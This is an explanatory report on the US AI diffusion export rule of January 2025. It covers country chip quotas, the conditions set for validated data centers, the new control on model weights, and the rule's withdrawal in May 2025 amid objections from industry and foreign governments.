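| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per parent company per year | 1,700 | 450 | No |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 13,200 | Yes |
| Ordinary licenses, with a government arrangement | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | 26,300 | Yes |
| National VEU | 5.064 billion TPP per company per country in 2027 | 320,000 | 84,400 | No |
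| Universal VEU | 7% of the company's AI compute per country | Varies | Varies | No |

### An American and an Indian company

Suppose an American cloud company owns the equivalent of one million H100s, with 700,000 in the United States, 250,000 in partner countries and 50,000 in Brazil. It wants to add 60,000 in India and 60,000 in Poland.

Without VEU status, the company cannot build either site. The small-order exception gives it 1,700 H100s a year for the whole company. Ordinary licenses would not be enough even if nobody else had applied, because each site needs more chips than the host country's allocation. BIS's published guidance counted any chips licensed to a company without VEU status against that allocation. This included companies from the United States and the 18 partners, although one clause in the rule promised them a presumption of approval, apparently wherever they built,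 and a lawyer might have cited it to get around the limit.

With universal status, the company can go ahead. Its total would rise to 1.12 million H100s, and it would pass each test:

- India and Poland: 60,000 ÷ 1,120,000 = 5.4% each, below 7%
- All middle countries, including Brazil: 170,000 ÷ 1,120,000 = 15.2%, below 25%
- United States: 700,000 ÷ 1,120,000 = 62.5%, above 50%

BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days, but the company also had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to each new site.

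If the Indian site does well and the company wants 100,000 H100s there, the 7% limit would require it to have about 1.43 million chips in total (100,000 ÷ 0.07), so it would first have to add roughly 270,000 elsewhere. It could also move the Polish project to Germany, where no country limit applies and the chips count toward the 75% that it must keep in the United States and partner countries.

An Indian company that wanted 60,000 H100s in India could buy 5,100 over three years under the small-order exception. An ordinary license could not cover the project unless India signed an arrangement with the United States to raise its national allocation, and the company would still have to compete with other buyers for a share of it.

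National VEU status would be enough by the third quarter of 2025, when the allocation reached 80,000 H100s. This route also depended on the Indian government. Under one provision, companies from the middle group could qualify only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, although under another, BIS might ask for assurances but did not have to. If either government later ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status.

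The Indian company could not obtain universal status, however secure its data centers were, because of where it was headquartered. It would have needed a separate national authorization for a site in Poland. But it did not have to keep a share of its chips in the United States, and it could have had 320,000 H100s in India by 2027. An American company relying on universal status would have needed more than 4.5 million H100s in total to have that many in India, though it could also have applied for national status there.

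### Why limit friendly countries?

One concern among officials was that Chinese companies would get around the controls through foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in the ChinaTalk discussion that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Goodrich mentioned reports of a data center whose operators packed up the chips and shipped them out after it passed an inspection by Nvidia.

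A limit on how many chips a country can buy does little to prevent smuggling or to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A smuggler can take 5,000 chips from a country that has only 50,000, and whether a Chinese company can rent chips depends on how the operator checks its customers. The rule dealt with both problems mainly through its conditions for data centers.

The limits make more sense as a way to keep the training of the most powerful models in the United States and partner countries. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave this as a purpose of the rule in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). In the rule's preamble, BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It said the country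 allocations would still let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

Goodrich also recalled that the American share of semiconductor manufacturing had fallen from nearly 40% in 1990 to under 20% as other governments offered subsidies, and that reversing the decline had cost billions. He feared that Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which are rich and want data centers, could draw AI computing away in the same way.

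Because chips were scarce, Washington could also use access to them as an incentive. Winter-Levy explains that BIS did not count approved companies' chips toward the country limit, to encourage foreign firms to adopt American standards. Rhodium Group infers that the United States wanted other countries to depend on its AI infrastructure before China could supply enough chips to offer an alternative. The White House said that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

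The Diplomat doubted that limits on chips could keep anyone from the frontier. It noted that DeepSeek had trained a leading model on just over 2,000 Nvidia chips of a kind weakened to comply with US controls, and argued that 50,000 H100s would therefore be plenty. Egan's point that followers need less compute than leaders partly answers this objection. But if the objection is right, it also weakens the complaint that the limits would have held other countries back.

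### The charge of central planning

On January 23, 2025, Brookings published an article attacking the rule as "a centrally planned global computing economy". The article argues that American officials would decide how many chips about 150 countries could have, regardless of demand, and then choose a few mostly American companies to distribute them. It calls these companies, the universal VEUs, a "cartel" that would work closely with its regulators to keep out newcomers, while the shortage raised prices. It says that universities and companies using the same chips for graphics or scientific calculations would also suffer.

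The 7% limit would also distort investment, according to Brookings. A company that reached the limit in three large markets, such as India and Brazil, would have 21% of its computing power there and could place only another 4% in all other middle countries combined. For a company with a million H100s, that is 40,000 chips to divide among almost 150 countries.

Heim and Goodrich responded in the ChinaTalk discussion that Microsoft, which had needed a license for every shipment to the UAE, would need one authorization for most of the world if it had universal status. They said customers everywhere outside the arms-embargoed group could still use American AI models through the cloud and rent computing power for nearly anything except training the very largest models. Goodrich added that a country such as Thailand would get more from spending $5 billion on using AI in its economy than on a national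 data center.

They also argued that the limits matched the existing distribution of AI compute. Heim believed that well over 75% of it was already in the United States and the 18 partner countries, and more than half in the United States alone. Epoch AI's later figures support him. They put the United States at 72% and China at about 10%, which leaves at most 18% for all other countries, including the 18 partners. In 2025 most companies could probably have met the percentages without moving any chips.

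But a worldwide average is a poor guide to a particular company or country. A cloud provider expanding quickly in Malaysia could reach 7% there while its worldwide share stayed well below 25%. Patel thought some blocked sales would be lost rather than redirected, because Western countries were short of data center space. Goodrich accepted that the large cloud companies would get approval much more easily than small foreign ones, which supports part of Brookings's argument about competition.

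"Central planning" is too strong a term for the whole system, because BIS did not set prices or choose each buyer, and most of the world's AI chips were in countries with no quota. The hardest part to defend is that BIS fixed quantities by country and by company up to three years ahead, for a product that improves much faster than that. Heim himself warned that any limit set on something growing exponentially will eventually be exceeded and needs constant revision. BIS would have had to redo its estimates every year for some 150 countries, and a mistake could have blocked a hospital's order as easily as one for a frontier training cluster.

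Some supporters of the rule's aims also wanted a simpler version. In April 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) endorsed the goal of protecting advanced AI but urged officials to limit any revised rule to what they could enforce. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the Trump administration's best choice was still some modified form of country tiers.

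## What did the rule require of data centers and AI developers?

Outside the United States and the 18 partner countries, only validated end users (VEUs) could obtain the largest quantities of chips. To qualify, a data center operator had to limit and disclose its ties to China, protect its buildings and computers to a US government standard, vet its staff, and let American officials inspect its records. A separate control covered the weights of the most powerful AI models. Nearly all of these terms concerned who could obtain chips and models, and none required developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

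On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the conditions applied, BIS decided not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, so no data center ever had to meet them. The conditions addressed a problem that Harithas (2025) describes in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Data centers tend to be built in countries where power is cheap and incentives are generous, and the United States cannot always count on those countries to share its priorities or keep China out.

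### Conditions for approved data centers

The conditions fill 19 paragraphs of supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the regulations, which AGORA reproduces. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed VEU status.

An applicant had to show that China and the other arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5 had no control or influence over it through owners, lenders or managers. BIS borrowed this test from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. The applicant also had to report any stake or loan from a D:5 company. The rule made an exception for investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, in firms listed on a stock exchange in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries. In a company worth $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of the shares, so a large firm would have had to trace even very small Chinese shareholders.

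Applicants could not have research agreements or joint activities with the military and intelligence bodies that the export rules restrict. They also had to obey American limits on investing in Chinese technology as if they were American. In private negotiations, the Emirati company G42 had already accepted similar terms on its Chinese investments.

The supply-chain condition required a company to stop depending on AI chips and advanced networking equipment from D:5 companies, and on anything on the US telecoms regulator's list of security threats, which includes Huawei and ZTE equipment.

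Computer security had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services for its own agencies, and High is its strictest level, meant for data whose loss could cause severe harm. The High level has about 410 security controls, such as those for access rights, encryption and backups. BIS also named nine controls individually, including tests in which specialists try to break into the building. Every year, an accredited auditor that had already certified a FedRAMP High provider had to confirm that the company complied.

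The rule also set physical requirements for data centers. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips and technology to detect tampering.

Everyone with access to the data center or its systems had to be vetted. The company could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a D:5 country, or for a company on certain US blacklists. People who had worked for any other Chinese company needed extra checks.

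Other conditions covered the chips from delivery to disposal. The company needed a secure shipping plan, had to report theft or loss within 30 days, and could not pass chips to D:5 companies without permission. Applicants for national VEU status, which covered one country, had to explain how they could prove that the chips were still in that country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a nearby secure server and back. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the signal returns within a millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers from the server.

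National VEUs had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when they applied, unless the law forbade it, and a list of current customers twice a year. Universal VEUs, the American and partner-country companies that could build almost anywhere, did not have to provide these lists. BIS also promised not to impose requirements on universal VEUs beyond those it had published, while a national VEU might face extra requirements depending on its location.

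All VEUs had to ensure that nobody used their chips to support D:5 militaries or for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression. Without BIS's permission, they could not train a model above the new weight control's threshold outside the United States and the partner countries, or rent chips to a company from any other country to train one. They could still sell access to finished models.

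Each January and July, companies had to submit an inventory of the chips they had received, and each February and August they had to account for the chips at each facility. They also had to keep records for five years and admit American officials for on-site reviews. If they broke the conditions, BIS could revoke their status or refuse them licenses.

Most of these duties were due to begin on May 15, 2025. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Designed to Protect American AI* (2025) identifies as covering chip and data security, AI cybersecurity, and personnel security. Approved companies could therefore have received chips for eight months before they had to meet the strictest security standards.

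The conditions served several purposes, and BIS had better means of checking some than others:

| Purpose | Main conditions | How BIS could check |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft and diversion | Ownership tests, FedRAMP High, guards, staff vetting, limits on moving chips | Annual audits, inventories, inspections |
| Favoring US and allied suppliers | No reliance on Chinese AI chips or networking equipment, limits on Chinese investments | Supply-chain plan, disclosures to BIS |
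| Limiting harmful uses | No support for D:5 militaries, mass surveillance or censorship | Customer lists from national VEUs, usage logs, the company's own monitoring |

The supply-chain condition belongs partly in the first row, since BIS regarded Chinese equipment as a security risk. The condition did not require American equipment, so a data center could have used networking equipment from Finland or Sweden. But American companies design nearly all non-Chinese AI chips, so in that market the condition favored American suppliers, whatever its purpose. Gibson Dunn expected the security requirements to draw countries toward American technology and standards in the long run.

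### The control on model weights

BIS had never before controlled the export of model weights. It reasoned that weights are easy to copy, so a single theft could spread a model permanently, and that someone who has them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

The new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A technical note explains the count for a simple network. Each piece of training data requires about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to correct the weights, which gives:

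Training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

A model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion pieces of text, would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and be controlled. A model with half as many weights, trained on the same data, would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations and not be controlled. Developers also had to count some of the computing used to create artificial training data if more than a tenth of the training relied on unpublished data from a single model.

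Countries with limited chip supplies could have reached the threshold. The ordinary allocation for most countries, 50,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. VEUs had promised not to use chips in those countries for training above the threshold. The rule did not prohibit buyers with ordinary licenses from doing so, although BIS could have added that condition to a license. The control on weights applied when they moved to another place or user, so a Brazilian company that trained a model and kept it on its own servers would apparently have needed no permission for the weights.

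The rule exempted published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that, for now, the benefits of open weights to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. A developer could also train an open model further and keep the result private without needing a license. The limit on this additional training was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or sometimes higher.

The compute threshold for closed models could rise, or "float upwards" in National Law Review's words, as open models improved. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt.

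In the preamble, BIS promised to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the text of the entry did not fully do so because it based the exemption on training operations rather than ability. If efficient methods could match the best open model with only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶. A closed model above that threshold would still have needed a license, even if it were no better than one that anyone could download.

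### Models trained abroad

BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to model weights by treating chips as essential equipment in a plant that produces models. If a developer used controlled chips to train a model above the threshold, the weights fell under US jurisdiction wherever the training took place. Fine-tuning the model later on other hardware did not change this.

To sell a copy of its weights to a bank in São Paulo, the Brazilian company would need a license for an in-country transfer. BIS would deny the license by default, because the bank is from outside the United States and the 18 partner countries. The company could instead publish the weights worldwide, including in China, without a license. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes this exclusion for published weights because it leaves most open-source AI development outside the controls.

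BIS could reply that there is little use in withholding material from one buyer when it is already available to everyone, and that few companies would give away a model that cost so much to train. That is a fair defense of the exemption as long as the best models stay private. If developers began publishing models as capable as the best closed ones, the control would protect very little.

The law firm Gibson Dunn calls the scope of the new foreign direct product rule "breathtaking" because few closed models at this scale would escape it. The firm also doubts that foreign developers would learn of the claim of US jurisdiction or submit to it. That doubt is reasonable, since officials can count servers at a port but have no comparable way to see a company copy a file.

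Companies from the United States and the partner countries could store controlled weights in most other countries without a license, even at a site without VEU status, if the site met the requirements in the three later security paragraphs. The weights had to be on devices that held no other organization's data, and the operator had to monitor and limit how fast information could leave through every connection. If someone could extract the full weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-reviewed interface, such as one that answers users' questions.

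Copying a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, in six months requires a transfer rate of about 127 kilobytes a second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection. The restriction would therefore have covered almost any useful link to the weights.

### Warning signs for cloud providers

A foreign company without chips could rent them in the United States, train a model there and export the weights to its own country. BIS responded with a new "red flag", a warning sign that exporters should investigate before going ahead. The red flag applied when a cloud provider helped train a model above the threshold for a company that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, outside the United States and the partner countries.

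BIS's main example is a customer that is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. If an Indian group's subsidiary rents a cluster in Virginia and receives the finished model weights there, the weights have not yet left the country. But the parent may want them in India, so the provider should ask whether the subsidiary plans to send them there before handing them over. If it does, the provider must apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. Mayer Brown warns that even handing over the weights within the United States could make the provider liable, depending on the facts.

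The red flag did not ban the rental, and it did not depend on what the model could do or what the customer wanted it for. Cloud providers with VEU status faced a stricter rule and could not offer such training without permission.

### Security conditions and AI safety rules

The diffusion rule consisted almost entirely of security conditions, which keep chips and weights away from people who should not have them. AI safety rules instead deal with what a model may do when its developer and authorized users run it, for example by requiring tests for dangerous abilities before release.

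Preventing the theft of model weights makes a developer's safeguards harder to remove. BIS also argued that slower diffusion would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections. But the rule did not require developers to install safeguards or use that time to study the risks. The US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models, had a formal role only in judging which closed models were less capable than the best open one.

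The restrictions on harmful uses came closest to a safety rule because they limited what customers could do with computing power, but they mostly addressed repression and foreign militaries. A VEU could have run a model on its chips that gave dangerous medical advice or helped with fraud without breaking any condition specific to AI.

The rule left much of AI development unregulated:

- It did not require testing, incident reports or disclosure of training data for any model.
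- It had no weight control for models below 10²⁶ operations, whatever their abilities. In the preamble, BIS warned about models trained on biological data, but ESM3, one of the largest biology models of 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold.
- It placed no new restrictions on access to finished models through apps and programming interfaces, which is how most people use them.
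- It did not require American developers to protect weights that they kept in the United States.
- It let American and partner-country companies show controlled weights to permanent employees of any nationality without a license under this control.

Data centers in the partner countries also had few duties. A German company could buy 100,000 H100s without meeting FedRAMP High. It had to promise not to pass on the chips, misuse them, or rent them to outsiders for training controlled models. If its purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, it also had to have its supplier send that promise to BIS.

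### What host countries already required

The European Union had gone much further in regulating models. Its AI Act, which covers EU members in the middle group such as Poland and Greece, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. They cover open-weight models too, and apply regardless of whose chips the developer used.

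India and Malaysia had no comparable law on AI models in January 2025, but both regulated computer security. Since 2022 India has required data centers and cloud providers to report cyber incidents within six hours. They must also record who their customers are, who owns those customers and why they want the service, and keep the records for five years after the customer leaves. An Indian operator would already have had much of the information BIS wanted. Malaysia's Cyber Security Act of 2024 requires risk assessments and audits from operators the government designates as critical.

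None of these laws required a private data center to trace its Chinese shareholders or exclude people who had once worked for the Chinese government. The diffusion rule would have added the most in those areas, where it served American foreign policy more than the safety of people in the host country.

### Cost and feasibility

Before the draft rule was released, Oracle executive Glueck (2025) called it "a highly complex and wildly overbroad attempt" to regulate AI in a post titled *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. Oracle sells cloud services and stood to lose sales, but the complaint about complexity is easy to support. An applicant had to follow ownership rules for defense contractors, cloud standards for federal agencies, military building criteria and guidance from the National Security Agency, all written for other purposes.

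BIS's published estimate of the burden gives little idea of the cost of compliance because it covers only paperwork. It leaves out the guards, auditors, building work and replacement of Chinese equipment. BIS expected about 800 additional submissions and put the time for each license application at 29.6 minutes. Even if all 800 were license applications, they would take only about 395 hours. Because export rules are exempt from the usual procedures, BIS also did not have to analyze the effects on small businesses.

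Large American cloud companies already ran FedRAMP High services for federal agencies, often in separate facilities. They had the staff and experience to extend those standards to more sites, as the rule would have required. A Kenyan or Malaysian operator that had never served the US government would have had to meet the standards from scratch, and its auditors would have needed FedRAMP High experience. So the security conditions, like the location limits, would probably have favored established American companies.

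Companies could avoid the VEU conditions by staying within the small-order exception or applying for ordinary licenses, even after a failed VEU application. But these routes were unlikely to provide enough chips for a large data center. The rule also gave companies a year to meet its most expensive requirements.

The rule also raised concerns about customers' privacy. Some cloud services offer confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a chip is processing it, so that the provider cannot read it. ITLawCo's *Confidential compute no more* argues that the rule put this privacy "under siege" by making providers monitor workloads and report on them. The text did not order providers to read customers' data, and they could have met the duties on customer lists and usage logs without doing so. But the rule also made VEUs responsible for ensuring that nobody used their chips for repression.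 Providers offering confidential computing could guarantee little about this, because they could check who their customers were but could not see the work itself.

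## Why was the diffusion rule withdrawn?

The diffusion rule was withdrawn mainly because the president changed. The Biden administration released it on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. The Trump administration therefore had to decide whether to enforce a policy it had not written, and chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign governments urged it not to. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

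The foreign governments' role in the withdrawal is harder to judge. If their objections led to it, countries that depend on American chips have some say over the terms of sale. Otherwise, they were spared the rule because of an American election, not their own influence.

### Little consultation and no explanation

BIS issued the policy as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, and allowed 120 days for comments. News of the plan had spread by early January, when Oracle's Ken Glueck attacked it. The European Commission also knew enough to object in advance. In their *Joint Statement* of January 13, commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they had "already shared our concerns" with the Biden administration, but the list of partner countries still left out most EU members. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret.

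The United States seems to have held most of its talks with affected governments after publishing the rule. Poland's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025) that it had expressed concern to the American ambassador on January 15 and been promised further consultations.

Governments also struggled to find out why they were in the middle group. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason, according to a Reuters story that Froggyweb republished. In February a European Commission official told members of the European Parliament that Washington "has simply not given us an explanation", as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*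 quotes the Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, wondering whether the motive was security or a wish "to slow down development in Switzerland".

If BIS wanted countries such as Poland and Singapore to tighten their export controls, it gave them very little guidance on how to do so. It had said publicly that the 18 partners had taken measures to prevent diversion, but Poland could not learn from this where its own laws fell short of Spain's. In February, Singapore's government told parliament that the United States had named no requirements for moving to another tier, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025).

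### How governments reacted

Virkkunen and Šefčovič wrote that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and should be able to buy chips without limits. The European Parliament was more worried that the rule treated member states differently. Its briefing *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) counts 17 affected members, including Cyprus, and reports a complaint that the rule endangered the single market and the EU's common approach to AI. Goods normally move freely from Germany to Poland, but a German company would have needed American permission to sell its advanced chips to a Polish one.

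Poland protested even though it did not expect to run out of chips. President Andrzej Duda said that being left out of the group of allies Washington trusted most would harm the country (translated by Small Wars Journal, 2025). Standerski expected Poland to use less than 10% of its limit that year. He objected that arbitrary American decisions made long-term planning difficult, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025). Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski later called the dispute "a storm in a teacup". He said the quota was five times what Poland needed, "but we were annoyed there were some categories and groups" (PAP, *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*).

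Switzerland worried that its three-year chip allocation would be too small. Its Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with a processor about as powerful as an H100, so a second machine of that size would have used roughly a fifth of the allocation. CH++, a Swiss group that promotes science and technology, estimated that the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60% of the allocation. The government opened talks with Washington and confirmed in April that it had hired the law firm Akin Gump to lobby for full access (Swissinfo, *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*).

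India was more restrained. Official sources told the news agency PTI that the government was assessing the effects on emerging technologies, according to *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (The Week, 2025). *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* (Outlook Business) reports that another official called the matter "not an immediate crisis" and said India would raise it through its existing technology dialogue with the United States. Israel also complained about its exclusion from the top group, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025).

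Singapore questioned unilateral controls in principle but prepared to work within them. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told parliament that any of 200 countries could issue such rules and that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce them (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025). The same day, the trade ministry promised to help local companies apply for national VEU status. It also wanted the large American cloud companies to keep operating in Singapore as universal VEUs.

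Malaysia's deputy minister Liew told parliament in February that the government would negotiate, and he encouraged American firms in Malaysia to take their objections to Washington, according to The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025). In March, the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States was demanding that Malaysia track Nvidia chips closely, and Malaysia planned to tighten its semiconductor rules in response (Jaiswal, 2025, *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports*).

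The Gulf states seem to have made their case mostly in private. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, met President Trump in Washington in March. The White House then announced an Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

### How companies lined up

Nvidia had the most obvious interest in opposing the rule, since limits on foreign buyers also limited its sales. Clarke reported in *Europe joins protests against Bidens’ AI chip sales restrictions* that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" and that the main American semiconductor trade association also protested. Nvidia and AMD argued that buyers might turn to China. Oracle, which was planning a large investment in Malaysian data centers, gave the same warning about its own market and wanted the government to "flood the zone" with American technology.

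Microsoft asked for a narrower change, urging the Trump administration to lift the restrictions for a group of American allies. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing on May 8 that Biden had sent 120 countries the message that "they couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025).

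The cloud companies' position fits poorly with a prediction by Brookings, one of the rule's harshest critics, that universal VEU status would turn a few mostly American companies into a protected cartel. Microsoft and Oracle were natural candidates for that status, but they apparently expected to lose more from restrictions on foreign customers than they would gain from weaker competition.

AI developers buy or rent chips, so their interests differed from those of chip sellers. Anthropic supported the rule in its April comments to BIS. It asked the government to let middle-tier countries with secure data centers buy more chips, tighten the exception for small orders, and spend more on enforcement. Anthropic presented its position as a matter of national security, but it would also benefit commercially from limits on chip access for Chinese developers and any other foreign company that might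 build a frontier model. OpenAI proposed keeping three tiers but admitting more countries to the top one.

Washington think tanks were also more favorable to the rule than the chip industry was. In *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), CNAS advised keeping something like the caps for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which it thought might be able to overtake the United States. It also wanted to keep the controls on model weights because they limited what Chinese companies could do with rented chips. If the administration dropped those controls, CNAS wanted it to at least require cloud providers to check who was using frontier-scale computing power.

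The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which favors a hard line on China, asked BIS to strengthen the framework. Its comment proposed giving countries priority according to how they screened foreign investment, controlled exports and protected university research. It would also have rewarded countries for supporting American foreign policy and for having AI regulations similar to American ones. Access to chips would therefore have depended on a buyer country's laws in areas that have little to do with data centers.

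### What BIS announced on May 13

By the time of the Senate hearing, the Trump administration had made public its plan to withdraw the rule. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, welcomed the plan and said that he and the committee's senior Democrat had together urged Biden not to adopt the rule (Eadicicco, *Trump to change controversial Biden-era restrictions on AI chip exports*). The witnesses included the chief executives of OpenAI, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to MeriTalk.

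BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), published five days later, gives two reasons for the withdrawal. The new requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with regulation, and the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. BIS said it planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and would issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date or details of its contents.

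BIS did not say that the rule would have failed to protect American technology. It still took diversion seriously, since on the day it announced the withdrawal it also published warnings about smuggling, Huawei chips and training Chinese models on American hardware.

BIS abandoned the diffusion rule on May 13, before it had received all the comments it had asked for. The European trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had submitted its response the day before, and the FDD's recommendations for strengthening the framework are dated May 15. The comments may have influenced officials, but BIS cannot have based its decision on a review of the full record.

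### Eighteen months on the books

The government announced that it would rescind the rule but did not legally do so at the time, although many news reports said it had. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explained that the government still had to publish a notice in the Federal Register, its official journal. Akin Gump's *New Updates for 19-May-2025* (2025) said the rule remained in effect while BIS declined to enforce it. This continued until the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

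For 18 months, therefore, the printed regulations did not match the ones BIS applied. In the summer of 2025, for example, a supplier shipping 5,000 H100s to a Swiss bank still needed a license under the printed text, because the requirement was worldwide and the order was too large for the small-order exception. BIS had gone back to applying the older rules, under which sales to a Swiss-owned buyer in Switzerland needed no license, but a supplier that shipped without one had only a press release to rely on.

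The risk of a penalty was probably small, because BIS would have had trouble justifying a case against a company that had relied on BIS's announcement. But the announcement was not a license, and BIS could have changed its instruction to enforcement officials without amending any regulation. The government can generally bring a civil case up to five years after a violation, and another administration could take office in that time.

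Companies also had to work out how much of the rule BIS had set aside. A summary in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) shows that the rule had changed much besides the country limits. Some of its provisions had replaced older ones that everyone expected to survive. The status of the headquarters test for Chinese subsidiaries, the most serious case, stayed unclear until May 2026.

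Foreign governments knew that the country limits were gone, but not what would replace them. Malaysia's trade ministry welcomed the American review on May 8, and Zafrul said that the industry was "very pleased" (The Star, *Miti welcomes US move to review AI chip export rules*, 2025). On the same day, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that Washington seemed ready to impose new controls on Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. A company planning a data center in Johor could not tell whether the controls on Malaysia would loosen or tighten.

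CNAS had warned in April that even a short pause could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. The 2022 and 2023 controls remained in force, so the pause did not open sales to China or remove the license requirement for the Gulf. The pause mattered most in countries those controls did not cover, such as Malaysia and Singapore, where local companies could again buy chips without a license.

### Weighing the explanations

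The timing is the strongest evidence that the rule was withdrawn because the president changed. Chip companies, senators from both parties and the European Commission had all objected before Biden left office, and he issued the rule anyway. Four months later, a different administration accepted the same objections and withdrew it. Kessler's statement was also openly partisan, rejecting the Biden administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies".

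A new president did not make withdrawal certain, however. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described competing factions and options ranging from no replacement to a worldwide license requirement. The two administrations also had similar aims. In January, Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called it "critical" to keep American leadership in AI (DW, *US places fresh export restrictions on AI chips*, 2025), and in May BIS promised to "maintain global AI dominance". The administrations disagreed about whether restricting sales to friendly countries would serve those aims.

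Industry lobbying helps explain why the new administration withdrew the rule. BIS's complaint about stifled innovation was similar to the chipmakers' argument, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy saw companies eager to open foreign markets as a particular source of pressure. But the administration did not always side with the chip industry. In April it had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Nvidia estimated would cost it up to $5.5 billion.

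Officials had reason to worry about the burden of administering limits for some 150 countries. *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, says the administration saw the framework as unenforceable because of the work that compliance involved. That is a good reason to simplify the rule but a poor one to negotiate country by country, which can take even more work. The Biden administration spent months in talks over G42 and never reached a wider agreement with the UAE.

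A preference for deals explains events in the Gulf better than those elsewhere. In Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025), a Polish correspondent recalled an April Reuters report that Trump saw chip policy as leverage in trade talks. Trump was visiting the Gulf when BIS announced the withdrawal. Because the 2023 license requirement still covered Saudi Arabia and the UAE, he could offer them chips without giving up control over the sales. But Poland, India and Switzerland could again buy most chips without a license, so Washington had less leverage over them. If leverage had been the only aim, the administration would have done better to keep the limits and offer exemptions in exchange for concessions.

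### Did foreign resistance work?

Some evidence suggests that objections from foreign governments contributed to the withdrawal. BIS named damage to relations with other countries as one of its two reasons, and the Associated Press described the decision as a response to complaints from industry and other countries. Polish ministers had raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Sikorski was glad that Rubio had "taken our arguments into account", and the digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, credited months of work by the Polish government.

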